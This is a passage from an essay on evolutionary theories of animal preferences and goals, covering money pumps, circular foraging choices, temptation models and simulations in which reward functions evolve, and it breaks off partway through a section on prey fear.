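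Sterelny does not think the argument carries over to desires. Other animals gain by deceiving a reed warbler, but the parts of its own body mostly succeed or fail together, so selection should make the body's signals about its needs clear and reliable. (Conflict between genes is an exception.) An animal that reliably feels thirsty can act on the feeling without picturing itself drinking. When it is both hungry and thirsty, an inherited order of priority can determine which need it meets first. Sterelny thinks only hominids, and perhaps a few other species, have preferences about states of the world. These preferences let an animal plan beyond its immediate feelings and cope with needs its ancestors never had. If he is right, selection has given most animals drives, and represented goals evolved late and in few species.

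Spurrett makes two replies. The first is that the body's signals can be unclear even without deception. Artificial sweeteners trigger sugar receptors, and the response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body. Even temperature is hard to measure from the inside. Cold receptors outnumber warmth receptors by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, so the brain has to combine many uneven signals to tell whether the person is cold.

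The second reply, which seems to me the stronger, is that even a perfectly clear signal of need would not settle what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A thirsty one can drink, but it can also eat, since most food contains water. These actions differ in how much energy and time they take and how dangerous they are. Danger can matter far more than the rest, because an animal can survive being a little hungry every day but not being eaten. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that a fixed order of priority wastes opportunities under these conditions. An animal that always put water before food would walk past a heap of fruit to get one more sip, while one with preferences could weigh the sip against the fruit.

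To compare actions, an animal needs a common measure of value. No single resource, such as calories, can be that measure, because the animal may be short of water or time instead. Spurrett therefore thinks that selection can favour brains that rank actions by something like utility, though he doesn't expect the ranking to be complete or accurate. An omnivore might rank foods finely but stop feeding and flee once danger passes a rough threshold, because a finer comparison would take too long.

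A common objection from robotics is that representing everything in one central place would slow the animal down. Spurrett answers with experiments on the neurons that control monkeys' eye movements. A monkey can't look up and down at once, so its brain has to choose between possible movements in any case. Platt and Glimcher found that, before the eyes moved, activity in the circuits for each target varied with the juice the monkey could expect from looking there. The brain was comparing values in circuits it needed anyway. Spurrett also points out that bees, cockroaches, crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses can learn from reward, which requires some way of registering how good an outcome is. If he is right that this amounts to having preferences, they are probably widespread and can't be limited to the most intelligent animals.

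However, preferences in his sense are not yet goals. They attach values to actions, and an animal can have them without representing what the actions bring about. Spurrett's example in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* is a model-free reinforcement learner, a computer program that starts with a guess about how much reward each action will bring in each situation. Whenever the actual reward differs from the guess, the program adjusts the guess by part of the difference. It can come close to the best possible choices without any model of how one situation leads to another.

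A rat that learned only in this way would fail the test in which an experimenter makes the food from a lever unpalatable. It would keep pressing because it would have learned that pressing is worth a lot, but not that the lever leads to that particular food. The argument from varied costs therefore gives good reason to expect inherited values and learning about actions, but it doesn't explain why an animal would keep an outcome in mind and look for new ways to reach it.

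### Saving effort

Armin Schulz tries to supply that argument in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*. He accepts that acting on representations is slower than acting on reflexes and takes more attention, but he thinks reflexes become wasteful when an animal needs many of them. An animal that relies on reflexes and can see, smell or hear a predator needs a separate link from each cue to the same response. An animal that represents the predator can connect all the cues to that representation and then needs only one link to the response. Drayson (2018), in *Armin W. Schulz, Efficient Cognition*, reports an example from Schulz's book in which this cuts sixteen behavioural dispositions to eight.

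Representing a goal could save even more, because the animal could compute what to do from the goal and its circumstances instead of storing a table of responses. Schulz also thinks such an animal would adjust more easily when the world changed, since it would have fewer links to revise. His main example is a great ape deciding which coalition to join. The offers can come in many forms, and the group's membership keeps changing, but the decision may depend on only a few things, such as the coalition's size and the ape's rank.

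Robson made a similar calculation. If an animal needed an innate instruction for each pair of foods it might have to choose between, ten foods would require 45 instructions, and an eleventh would add ten more. If it instead had a value for each food, it would need only ten values, and an eleventh food would add one. Past a certain number of foods, using values takes fewer resources than using instructions, even if the ability to compare values takes many.

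Both calculations count items without establishing what resources each item uses. Vromen asks why innate behaviour should work through separate instructions for pairs. He adds that an animal with values has to use energy comparing them every time it chooses, whereas Robson assumes that the ability to compare takes a single fixed amount of resources. Drayson has the same worry about Schulz. A reflex-driven animal doesn't look through a stored table of its sixteen dispositions, so eight representations might use more energy than sixteen reflexes. She also mentions crickets, which are steered towards a calling mate by the placement of their hearing organs, apparently without representing where the mate is. Schulz may well be right about apes, but nobody can tell from the number of links alone when representing a goal starts to use fewer resources than relying on reflexes.

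### Does competition punish inconsistent animals?

An animal's inherited values might be inconsistent. In a money pump, a chooser with circular preferences pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start. This seems to explain why selection would remove the inconsistency. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the money pump argument to a paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes.

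Philosophers use this story to argue that circular preferences are irrational. An evolutionary argument must instead show that real animals with such preferences leave fewer offspring. *Agency and Coherence*, an essay its author calls "spitballing", tries to show this. It describes a population of replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some will turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, like a squirrel that carries its nuts from an oak to a stump, then to a burrow, then back to the oak. Such a squirrel wastes energy even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Replicators that don't undo their own work will reach useful situations more often and leave more copies. Once they are common, they can also exploit the inconsistent replicators, which puts those at an even greater disadvantage.

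The argument also applies to some changes of preference over time. An animal that gives five apples for two oranges on Monday and takes four apples for the same two oranges on Tuesday has lost an apple. If its preferences changed at random, selection would tend to act against such changes. But if the animal needed an orange's nutrients on Monday and had enough of them by Tuesday, it might have gained from both exchanges. The argument therefore gives a reason for preferences to stay stable only while the animal's needs are unchanged.

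It isn't clear how much inconsistent preferences harm an animal in practice. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016) argues that deliberate exploitation of them is rare, because most dealings with the world and with other people are neutral or cooperative. This may understate the danger in nature, where predators and parasites are common, but the predators that lure fireflies don't rely on circular preferences. They use false flashes, which can attract a firefly even if it ranks mates with perfect consistency. Hostile surroundings select against animals that are easy to fool, and an animal with consistent preferences can still be easy to fool.

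There are other ways to avoid being money-pumped. Someone who foresees the whole series of trades can refuse the first one, though Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, designs a new series to get around this reply. The reply is of little use to a squirrel that can't look several steps ahead, so the argument may be stronger for simple animals than for people. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* raises the possibility that an animal might prefer A to B so slightly that it wouldn't accept even the smallest loss it could realistically face in a trade. More generally, *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump conclusions depend on assumptions about how the chooser behaves, not just on mathematics, and these assumptions may be false.

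Consistency also takes time and energy. A comment on *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that is always consistent with one that makes an inconsistent move in 1 per cent of its steps but takes 1 per cent less time over each step. If a single inconsistent move loses the race, the faster agent wins only when it makes none. Its chance of doing so over *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, which stays above one half up to 68 steps, so it usually wins short tasks but loses long ones. Both percentages are invented, so the exact number means little, but the comparison shows why selection needn't remove every inconsistency. A squirrel that takes twice as long to rank its nuts may lose more to the weather and other squirrels than it would through an occasional wasted trip.

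Consistent preferences may also be bad for an animal's fitness. Veit (2024) draws on the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* Kacelnik distinguishes the economist's idea of rationality as consistency from the biologist's idea of it as maximising fitness. A seabird that always preferred plastic to fish, and fish to seaweed, would have preferences that fit a utility function, but it would soon starve. Selection acts on the results of choices, so it favours consistency only as far as consistency improves those results.

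### When a fixed response does better

Some animals do better by behaving the same way in every situation. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, model a jellyfish that can either swim fast all the time, which protects it from predators but uses a lot of energy, or develop a sensor and flee only when it detects something. In one of their illustrations, a predator is present a quarter of the time. Failing to flee from it reduces fitness by 40 units, so a jellyfish that never fled would lose 10 units on average. Fleeing when there is no predator reduces fitness by just under 7 units, and this would happen three quarters of the time to a jellyfish that always fled, for an average loss of about 5.

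Compared with a jellyfish that always swims fast, one with a sensor saves energy whenever it correctly stays calm, but it loses whenever it misses a predator. It does better overall if

5 × (1 − false-alarm rate) − 10 × (miss rate) > cost of the sensor.

Suppose the jellyfish has 20 per cent false alarms and misses 30 per cent of predators. It gains 4 units and loses 3, but the model assumes that the sensor requires about 1.4, so constant swimming is better. If the same jellyfish flees from fainter signals, it has 50 per cent false alarms but misses only about 9 per cent of predators, and it does slightly better than constant swimming with the same sensor. A poor sensor can therefore be worth having if the animal is biased towards avoiding the more serious mistake.

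Turner and colleagues also find that when predators become deadlier, animals with crude sensors may do best to lose them and rely on a permanent defence, such as poison, while animals with good sensors may do best to improve them. Whether selection adds to an animal's abilities can therefore depend on what its ancestors already had. The model covers both the first use of information and the later improvement of sensors and of the threshold for fleeing, but a reflex would be enough for all of this, whereas an animal that represents goals has to grow and maintain much more than a sensor.

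Selection should favor fixed responses when one cue reliably indicates one good action, when delay is dangerous, or when a part of the body has only one use. A blink meets all three conditions. Newborn mammals do better to start suckling at once than to explore alternatives. Some sea slugs would eat their own eggs, but a hormone released during laying suppresses feeding, so they don't need to value the eggs.

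Selection should favour inherited values with free actions under a different set of conditions. The valued outcomes must keep improving fitness for many generations, while the best way to obtain them changes faster than selection can follow. The animal must be able to detect those changes and have several possible actions whose benefits and drawbacks differ. Choosing well must also add more to fitness than the nervous tissue and the time spent choosing take away. Finally, mutation must produce suitable variants for selection to favour.

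Many animals probably meet these conditions for food, water, mates and safety, so there is a good theoretical case for inherited values that are stable across generations. In the foraging model, values are also stable within a lifetime, but only because Robson and Robalino give the animal a single function λ for turning food into offspring. If the value of a fig depended on the season, the animal's age or what else was available, an animal that kept valuing figs the same way could leave fewer offspring than one whose preferences shifted.

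## Models in which selection favours changing or inconsistent preferences

Circular preferences can be the best policy for a forager, although the money pump makes them look like a handicap. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) describes a forager that, under some conditions, maximises its rate of food gain by taking B when A and B are on offer, C when B and C are on offer, and A when A and C are on offer.

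### Circular choices that bring in more food

The result depends on two premises set out in a statement from the University of Bristol. The first is that the foods available now indicate which foods will be available soon. The second is that at least one food takes a different amount of time to handle than the others, where handling includes catching, opening and eating. An animal handling one item can't take another, and in the meantime the other may vanish or a better one may appear. An item's value therefore depends on what else is nearby.

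An invented example, much simpler than the published model, shows how this can produce circular preferences. A gull feeds at rock pools, where it may find a crab, a shrimp or a fish. The tide covers each pool ten minutes after the gull arrives, so any food it leaves for later is available only until then.

| Prey | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes it stays within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, crab | 6 | 6 | 3 |
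| B, shrimp | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C, fish | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the pool holds the crab and the shrimp. If the gull eats the crab first, the shrimp is gone by the time it finishes, and it gets 6 units of energy. If it eats the shrimp first, the crab is still there two minutes later, and it gets 9. When the pool holds the shrimp and the fish, the gull gets 3 units if it starts with the shrimp and 8 if it starts with the fish. When the pool holds the crab and the fish, it can eat only one, and the crab provides 6 units while the fish provides 5. Every visit lasts ten minutes, so the gull maximises its rate of gain by getting the most energy from each pool. It should therefore take the shrimp over the crab, the fish over the shrimp, and the crab over the fish.

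No scores for the three animals could produce these choices. A gull that stuck to a single ranking would start with the wrong prey in at least one kind of pool. The least harmful mistake, starting with the fish instead of the crab, would lose one unit.

If all three animals are in the pool, the gull does best to eat the shrimp and then the crab, for 9 units. So it starts with the fish when the pool holds only the fish and the shrimp, but with the shrimp when the crab is there too. This breaks another rule of rational choice, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding an option should not change the choice between the others unless the chooser takes the new one. McNamara and his colleagues found violations of this rule in their model too.

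The economist Herbert Gintis did not find the result surprising. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), he replied that the choices only seem to break the rules because there are really more than three options. The gull example supports his argument, because the gull is choosing between plans, such as "shrimp, then crab" for 9 units or "fish, then shrimp" for 8, and it always picks the plan with the highest score. But a biologist who records only which animal the gull takes first cannot predict its choice at the third kind of pool from its choices at the other two. Transitivity is useful mainly because it is supposed to allow such predictions.

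### Hunger, and places where the animal isn't feeding

The gull's circle does not depend on how hungry it is. According to the Bristol statement, earlier work had relied on changes in the animal's state, which can also make consistent preferences a bad idea. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* gives the basic reason, which is that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option.

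*The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes animals whose richest feeding places are also the most dangerous. A well-fed animal should feed where it is safe, and a starving one where it is most likely to find food. For an animal in between, the best choice can depend on a place it is not using, because it could fall back on that place if it became hungrier later.

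A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. A small bird needs one meal before dark to survive the night, and has time for two attempts, one in the afternoon and one in the evening. In the hedge it is safe but finds a meal only 40 per cent of the time. On the lawn a hawk kills it 10 per cent of the time, and if it survives it finds a meal 80 per cent of the time. If these are the only two places, a bird that is still hungry in the evening should try the lawn, where it has a 72 per cent chance of living through the night. Its overall chance of survival is then 83 per cent if it starts in the hedge and 85 per cent if it starts on the lawn, so it should start on the lawn.

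Now someone puts out a bird table where a meal is certain but a cat kills the bird 15 per cent of the time. A bird that is still hungry in the evening should use the table, which gives it an 85 per cent chance of survival. With the table to fall back on, an afternoon in the hedge gives an overall chance of survival of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.85, or 91 per cent, against 87 per cent for the lawn, so the bird should now begin in the hedge. The table changes the bird's choice even on days when it finds a meal in the hedge and never uses the table.

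An animal's past state can also affect its preferences. Fawcett and his colleagues discuss animals that prefer a food they first met when hungry, even over a more profitable one. They report simulations in which this bias evolves if times of plenty and scarcity alternate slowly, the best food differs between them, and the animal cannot tell directly which it is in. Hunger is a sign that times are bad, which is when mistakes matter most, so it helps if food eaten when hungry leaves a stronger impression. Two animals in the same condition, facing the same two foods, may then choose differently because of what happened to them months before.

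### Two explanations of poor choices

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, concentrate on two explanations for why animals sometimes choose badly. The first is that selection shapes rules by how well they perform in the settings where animals evolved. Several rules may do well there, but some of them may do very badly in a new setting such as a laboratory. The second is that the theorists were wrong about the best choice because the setting they studied left out something that matters.

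They illustrate the first explanation with the debate about the matching law. Gallistel's *Deconstructing law of effect* explains matching as a robust tendency of animals to divide their effort in proportion to what they get. An animal that gets two thirds of its food in one place spends two thirds of its foraging time there.

Whether this is a good rule depends on how the food renews itself. A bird might catch one insect a minute at a stream for as long as it stays, while on a nearby bush a berry ripens every two minutes and hangs there until picked. If flying between them takes no time, the bird does best by staying at the stream and leaving only to pick each new berry, which brings in almost 1.5 items a minute. A bird that follows the matching law can end up spending half its time at each place, where it gets half an insect and half a berry a minute, one item in total. If the stream were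 a second bush, however, matching would do almost no harm, because a bird that visited both bushes often would pick nearly every berry. Selection would therefore act only weakly against matching among birds that lived only on berries.

The two explanations can apply to the same animal. Suppose an experimenter offers the gull a crab and a shrimp and takes away whichever it doesn't choose. The gull picks the shrimp, as it would at a pool, and gets 3 units when it could have had 6. Its circular choices are optimal at the pools but lose it food in the laboratory. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist quoted in Nature News, suspects that something like this explains many reports of irrational animals. In nature, an animal usually has to decide whether to spend time on the item in front of it or keep looking, rather than choose between two items side by side.

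The second explanation is easy to abuse, since a theorist can defend almost any odd choice by adding some complication to the animal's world. Fawcett and colleagues recognise this and want models to predict where a bias should be strong and where it should be weak. They expect some biases to be stronger in animals that depend on clumped, short-lived food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazers. They also criticise a model in which irregular choices did better than consistent ones even though current options gave no clue to later ones. That model left out every rule that takes the animal's energy reserves into account, including the best one. Pete Trimmer, a co-author of the 2014 model, adds that much of the time we simply make errors.

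### Temptation

Hunger and the gull's rock pools change what is best for an animal to do. Some economists argue that selection can also favour shifts in preference that have no such direct reason. For example, a person may be happy with a salad until somebody at the next table orders a steak, even though the salad hasn't changed.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain this by the quality of people's information. They suppose that among our ancestors the dangers of hunting changed quickly but visibly, so a hunter who thought a trip too risky was often right. The risk of famine changed little over the generations and was rarely apparent, so someone who thought there was no need to eat was often wrong. People who liked meat very much would have gone on hunts they rightly feared, while people who liked it only a little would have left food in front of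 them uneaten. A moderate liking for meat, together with displeasure at leaving visible meat uneaten, avoids both mistakes, because the displeasure makes people eat what is in front of them without sending them out hunting.

In the model, a person can accept an option, such as a meal, or refuse it. Accepting leads to reproductive success with probability *p* and refusing with probability *q*. The person has only estimates of these probabilities, and forms them all by the same rule, however good or bad the information is. Success has a utility of 1, and selection can attach a bonus *w* to accepting, so the person accepts when

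estimate of *p* + *w* > estimate of *q*.

A small change in *w* alters only nearly tied decisions, so the best *w* is the one at which accepting and refusing lead to success equally often in tied decisions.

In one example, *q* is fixed at 1/2, but the person's estimate of it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The person knows *p* exactly. When a steak is at hand, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere from 3/8 to 3/4. A decision is tied when the estimate of *q* equals *p* + *w*, which cannot happen if *p* is above 1 − *w*, because the estimate never exceeds 1. Among tied decisions, *p* is therefore equally likely to be anywhere from 3/8 to 1 − *w*. Its average is 1/2, the value of *q*, when 1 − *w* is 5/8, so the best bonus is 3/8.

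When someone has to hunt for the steak, *p* varies more, from 1/8 to 1, though its average is the same. The same reasoning now gives a best bonus of only 1/8, because a low estimate of *p* is more likely to mean that accepting really is a bad idea. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that selection can't attach a different pleasure to a hunted steak. Selection can still produce both bonuses if eating any steak adds 1/8 and leaving a visible one uneaten subtracts 1/4.

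This gives people a reason to keep cashews in the pantry even if they are sure they would resist a bowl on the table. It also distinguishes temptation from impatience, since junk food can be harder to refuse in plain view than in a cupboard, even though the delay before eating it is almost the same.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that selection can adjust pleasures but can't build in the right way of forming beliefs for each situation. As in Rayo and Robson's model, perfect knowledge would make the extra pleasures unnecessary. Samuelson and Swinkels reply that a mutation can easily make someone like carrots a little more, whereas inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take vastly more trial and error to evolve. This is convincing about vitamins, but a species that can learn when hunting is dangerous might also be able to learn to distrust its own confidence about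 famine. Better-informed decisions also don't always get the smaller bonus. In another of their examples, the person has relatively better information about the unseen option, yet selection still favours a push against it and no push either way on the visible option.

The same approach explains why some motives hardly change in response to new evidence. Suppose that each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise has no noticeable effect. A poisonous mushroom kills two in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest sick. The mushroom is more dangerous on any one occasion, but survivors learn to avoid it. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning, and has a 63 per cent chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore expect selection to favour a fear of snakes that persists even when somebody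 says there are none.

### A scale that moves, and wanting more than one will enjoy

Robson and Robalino discuss another kind of shift, caused by noise in the brain. Nerve cells have a maximum firing rate, and their firing varies from moment to moment, so the brain confuses two values if their signals are too close. It will make fewer mistakes if it uses most of its range of signals for the values it is likely to meet. When circumstances change, the way it assigns signals to values should change too.

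Suppose, as a deliberate oversimplification, that a brain can register a food's value only as a whole number from 0 to 4. In a rich season, foods are worth up to 100 units, and the signal rises by one for every 25 units. In a poor season, no food is worth more than 40 units. On the rich-season scale, foods worth 26 and 39 units would both register as 1. If the signal now rises by one for every 10 units, they register as 2 and 3, and the animal can pick the better one.

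The new scale can reverse a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, although it does not reverse the order of any two foods. Suppose an animal can have either 40 units of food for certain or an even chance of 80 or nothing, and it picks the option with the higher average signal. On the scale for the rich season, the sure food registers as 1 and the gamble averages 1.5, so the animal takes the gamble. On the scale for the poor season, 40 and 80 units both register as 4, the highest possible signal. The gamble then averages only 2, so the animal takes the sure food.

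A moving scale can also separate decision utility, the value that guides a choice, from experienced utility, the satisfaction that follows it. People often expect a success to make them happier, or happy for longer, than it does. In *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (2011), Robson and Samuelson argue that selection may favour this error.

Suppose an animal's satisfaction is the food it gets each day minus the amount it is used to. Its territory provides 6 units a day and a better one would provide 10, but moving is unpleasant enough to count as a loss of 2. The animal would enjoy the extra 4 units only until it got used to them. If it foresaw this and cared only about lasting satisfaction, it would stay. If it instead expects to keep enjoying the extra food, it moves and eats better for the rest of its life. Animals that eat more leave more descendants, so selection favours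 the animal that wrongly expects its satisfaction to last. Its wish for a better territory can be quite stable, even though getting one never satisfies it for long.

Animals might judge things against the past for reasons other than noise. Honeybees used to a 50 per cent sugar solution abandon a 20 per cent solution more readily than bees that have never had anything better. Fawcett and his colleagues suggest that an animal can learn something from past conditions about how its surroundings change, and so about what to expect next. A bee that has known better flowers may therefore have good reason to look for them.

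### Motives that reduce the animal's own reproduction

All of these animals pursue something that raised their own reproduction in the past. Among other members of the species, selection can favour motives that lower it. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, in *Homo Moralis* (2013), study a population whose members meet in pairs and cannot see each other's motives. Let π(*x*, *y*) be what an individual gains in fitness if it does *x* and its partner does *y*. Alger and Weibull show that selection can favour individuals who maximise

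(1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*).

The first part is the individual's own gain. The second is what it would gain if its partner acted as it does, which resembles the moral question "what if everyone did that?" The weight on the second part, κ, runs from 0, for someone purely selfish, to 1. Selection favours a weight equal to the degree of assortment, which is how much more often individuals with the same inherited motives meet each other than they would by chance. The most obvious cause is kinship.

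Suppose that helping gives the partner 3 units of fitness and takes 1 from the helper. An individual saves a unit by refusing, whatever its partner does, so nobody who cared only about their own fitness would help. Now suppose a rare type has a one-in-two chance of meeting its own kind, roughly as full siblings do. In a population where nobody helps, everyone gets 0. A rare helper averages ½ × 3 − 1, or 0.5, so helpers spread. Once helpers are common, each gets 2, while a rare refuser receives help only half the time and averages 1.5. The refuser does worse even though helping would have lowered its own fitness in every meeting. If pairs formed at random, refusers would do better than helpers.

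Other motives spread because rivals can see them. Suppose one animal divides a carcass worth 10 units, and a second can accept its share or start a fight that destroys the meat. If the second animal cares only about food, it will accept 1 unit, and the first, knowing this, will leave it 1. If the first can see that the second would fly into a rage at a small share, it does better to leave 5. Fighting would leave the second animal worse off than accepting a small share, but it rarely has to fight. This works only as long as rivals can recognise the temper and bluffers cannot easily copy it.

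### Is fitness the stable goal underneath?

A defender of stable goals could say that these animals keep the same goals and vary only in how they pursue them. The gull always wants the most energy, the small bird always wants to survive the night, and the helper always spreads its genes. On this view, selection gives animals a stable goal, fitness, and their shifting preferences are means to it.

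The reply explains changes in preference that would otherwise look like noise. It also predicts when they should occur, which a list of what animals happen to want could not do. If prey stayed in the gull's pools for the whole ten minutes, the order in which the gull ate them would not matter, and its preferences would have no reason to be circular. If our ancestors' beliefs about eating had been as reliable as their beliefs about hunting, Samuelson and Swinkels would have no reason to expect a visible steak to be so tempting.

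But fitness doesn't have to be the animal's own goal, just as it isn't the goal of a person eating ice cream. The gull in the laboratory keeps choosing the shrimp even though it now gets less food, unless it can learn that the crab won't be there afterwards.

The constant goal is also hard to identify, because the models do not all maximise the same thing. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* points out that behaviour can be irrational for an individual but not for a population. Suppose that birds breed once and nest either in a valley, where they raise three young in a dry year and none in a wet one, or on a hill, where the reverse is true. Six years in ten are dry. A bird that wanted the most offspring on average would always choose the valley, for an average of 1.8 against 1.2. But a family line that always did so would die out in the first wet year. Over many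 years, a line grows fastest if each member picks the valley with probability 0.6, and it then multiplies by 3 × 0.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4, or about 1.53, in a typical year. Selection here favours birds that make different choices in identical circumstances, even though those that choose the hill lower their own expected number of offspring.

The helpers cause a similar difficulty. One can describe them as maximising inclusive fitness, which counts effects on relatives in proportion to how closely they are related. This works well when the effects of helping add up, but less well when the value of one animal's help depends on whether the other helps too. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that the idea of fitness maximisation is poorly regarded among population geneticists, though many other biologists still describe organisms as if they were trying to maximise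 their fitness. He distinguishes four versions of the idea. Someone who says that fitness is the stable goal has to choose one of them and show that it holds for these animals.

The reply also makes the claim about stable goals much weaker because, like Okasha's account, it leaves open whether an animal keeps wanting the same things. If the only stable goal is fitness, then a gull that prefers crab to fish, fish to shrimp and shrimp to crab has a stable goal, and so does a person who wants a steak only when it is visible. Almost any animal would count as having a stable goal if a theorist could keep redescribing its options until its choices fitted one.

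A more modest version of the claim would be easier to defend. Perhaps the gull's stable goal is food, and it eats its prey in whatever order brings in the most. An experimenter could test this by changing how long the rejected items stay within reach. Latty has suggested a similar test, in which animals are trained on foods that disappear and reappear with different probabilities. If a gull gave up its circular choices once the rejected crab stopped being available, it would be correcting its actions by their results. If it kept making those choices for hundreds of trials, it would be following a rule that used to bring in food, which it had either inherited or learned too well.

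## Simulations in which goals evolve

Simulated creatures are easier to study than gulls because a researcher can inspect every connection in their brains and rerun their evolution from the start. But the researcher also designed the creatures, and may have built in what selection is supposed to have produced.

### Inherited judgements and learned actions

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) put simulated creatures in a grid world with plants to eat, trees for shelter, walls, and carnivores to avoid. Each creature had two small neural networks that received what it could see, its health and its energy as inputs. The evaluation network scored the creature's situation, and the action network determined its next move. The creature inherited the starting state of both networks, but only the action network could change during its life.

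Creatures learned by comparing their scores before and after each move. If a creature stepped towards a plant and its score rose from 0.4 to 0.6, its action network changed to make that move more likely in similar situations. If the score fell, the move became less likely. The evaluation network therefore served as a set of inherited likes and dislikes. A creature whose network gave high scores to carnivores would have learned to approach them, and would probably have left few offspring.

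Populations with both selection and learning lasted longest, and learning alone did better than selection alone. Ackley and Littman published no statistical tests, so *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt their simulated world and ran each version 4,000 times. It also tested creatures controlled by short lists of rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps before the last creature died, with runs capped at 2,000 steps.

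| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Selection only | 837 | 1,013 |

Combining selection with learning worked best again, but selection contributed little. Adding it to networks that could already learn extended survival by 61 steps, while replacing the networks with rule lists extended it by 202. Networks with selection but no learning died out sooner than creatures that walked at random, which lasted 864 steps on average. Selection might do better with more time, since the original experiment included runs of more than three million steps.

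In the long runs, selection maintained the inherited judgements only at first. Early on, a creature that scored plants highly had an advantage because it learned to approach them. But learning takes time, and a mutant that approached plants from birth could start eating sooner. As such mutants spread, the learned behaviour became an instinct, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. Once newborns approached plants anyway, a creature with a faulty evaluation network could eat nearly as well as its neighbours, so selection no longer removed the faults. This is called shielding, because the instinct shields the faults from selection.

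Shielding weakens the inference from stable behaviour to stable goals. The creatures could keep approaching plants for thousands of generations while the judgement that first taught them to do so decayed. If the instinct later stopped working, they would lack the judgement to learn something better. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that real evolution may follow a related path. Individuals first learn from reward which behaviours are useful, and selection then gradually adds other kinds of information to the learning process, until the species depends much less on reward.

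### Rewards that differ from fitness

Engineers choose the reward that a reinforcement learning program learns to increase. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) for the view that reward in animals ultimately comes from evolution. Singh and his colleagues imitated evolution by searching through many possible rewards. They gave each one to a learning program and scored it by the fitness that the program achieved over its life. The best reward was often something other than fitness itself.

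An invented example shows why. A simulated squirrel lives for 20 days and spends each day either gathering seeds or working on nuts. Each day of gathering seeds adds 1 unit to its fitness. Its first three days on nuts add nothing, because it hasn't yet learned to open them, but every later day on nuts adds 3 units. The squirrel tries each activity once, then always does whichever has brought more reward per day so far.

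If the squirrel's reward is fitness, its first day with seeds brings 1 and its first day with nuts brings 0, so it gathers seeds for the rest of its life and ends with 19 units of fitness. If it also gets a bonus reward of 2 for working on nuts, whether or not they open, the first day with nuts brings 2, so it keeps working on them. It spends 19 days on nuts, 16 of them successfully, and ends with 49 units of fitness, counting its one day of seeds. A search over rewards would therefore pick the squirrel that enjoys nut-cracking for its own sake over the squirrel that values only fitness.

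The best reward depends on the learner and the length of its life. A more patient squirrel that tried each activity for five days would discover the value of nuts without a bonus and end with 41 units. If squirrels lived for only four days, the bonus would be harmful, because they would die before opening a nut. Robson's animals need inherited tastes because they have too few offspring to learn from, but this squirrel gets a clear signal every day and just gives up too soon. The bonus corrects for that, but it would also keep the squirrel cracking nuts and ignoring the seeds if someone emptied all the nuts.

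Designers who guess at a reward can get it badly wrong. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, let simulated creatures decide when to mate and rewarded them for gaining energy. As the creatures learned, they lost interest in mating. Adding a reward for mating fixed the problem.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, left more of this to selection. They criticised Ackley and Littman's experiment for making the evaluation network's task too easy, since health and energy largely determined which creatures lived and reproduced. Their own creatures got no such hints. In one of their worlds, a creature faces a row of four switches and has to flip one each turn. It gains a unit of fitness if exactly two switches are then on, loses a unit if three or four are on, and otherwise gains and loses nothing.

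The creature can't keep two on, because it has to flip something every turn. If it switches one off, it gets 0 and can return to two on the next turn, for an average of half a unit per turn. If it switches a third one on, it loses a unit and regains it by returning to two, for an average of 0. A creature that can learn therefore needs an inherited sense of which patterns are good, although nothing in the patterns is labelled as food or danger.

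In some of these simulations, selection produced evaluations accurate enough that learning improved the creatures' behaviour. The evaluations were also systematically distorted, but many of the distortions made good behaviour more likely, for example by making important features of the world easier to learn. Results were less encouraging in other worlds and with other designs of creature, so selection did not reliably produce useful motives even in worlds with only sixteen possible situations.

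### Prey that fear predators, and prey that don't

A goal that evolves once may not last. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, followed the rewards of simulated prey for nearly 500 generations. The prey ate food that appeared at random places, while predators hunted them. Each newborn started with a random neural network and had to learn how to behave from scratch. It inherited only four numbers, which determined how rewarding it found eating, moving, seeing other prey and seeing predators. At each step its reward was

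*w*₁ × (items eaten) + 0.01*w*₂ × (effort) + 0.1*w*₃ × (closeness of nearest prey) + 0.1*w*₄ × (closeness of nearest predator).

Effort and closeness range from 0 to 1. An animal with a *w*₁ of 10 and a *w*₄ of −20 would get 10 for each meal and lose 1 for each step it spent with a predator at a closeness of 0.5. All four weights began near zero, and mutation could raise or lower them.

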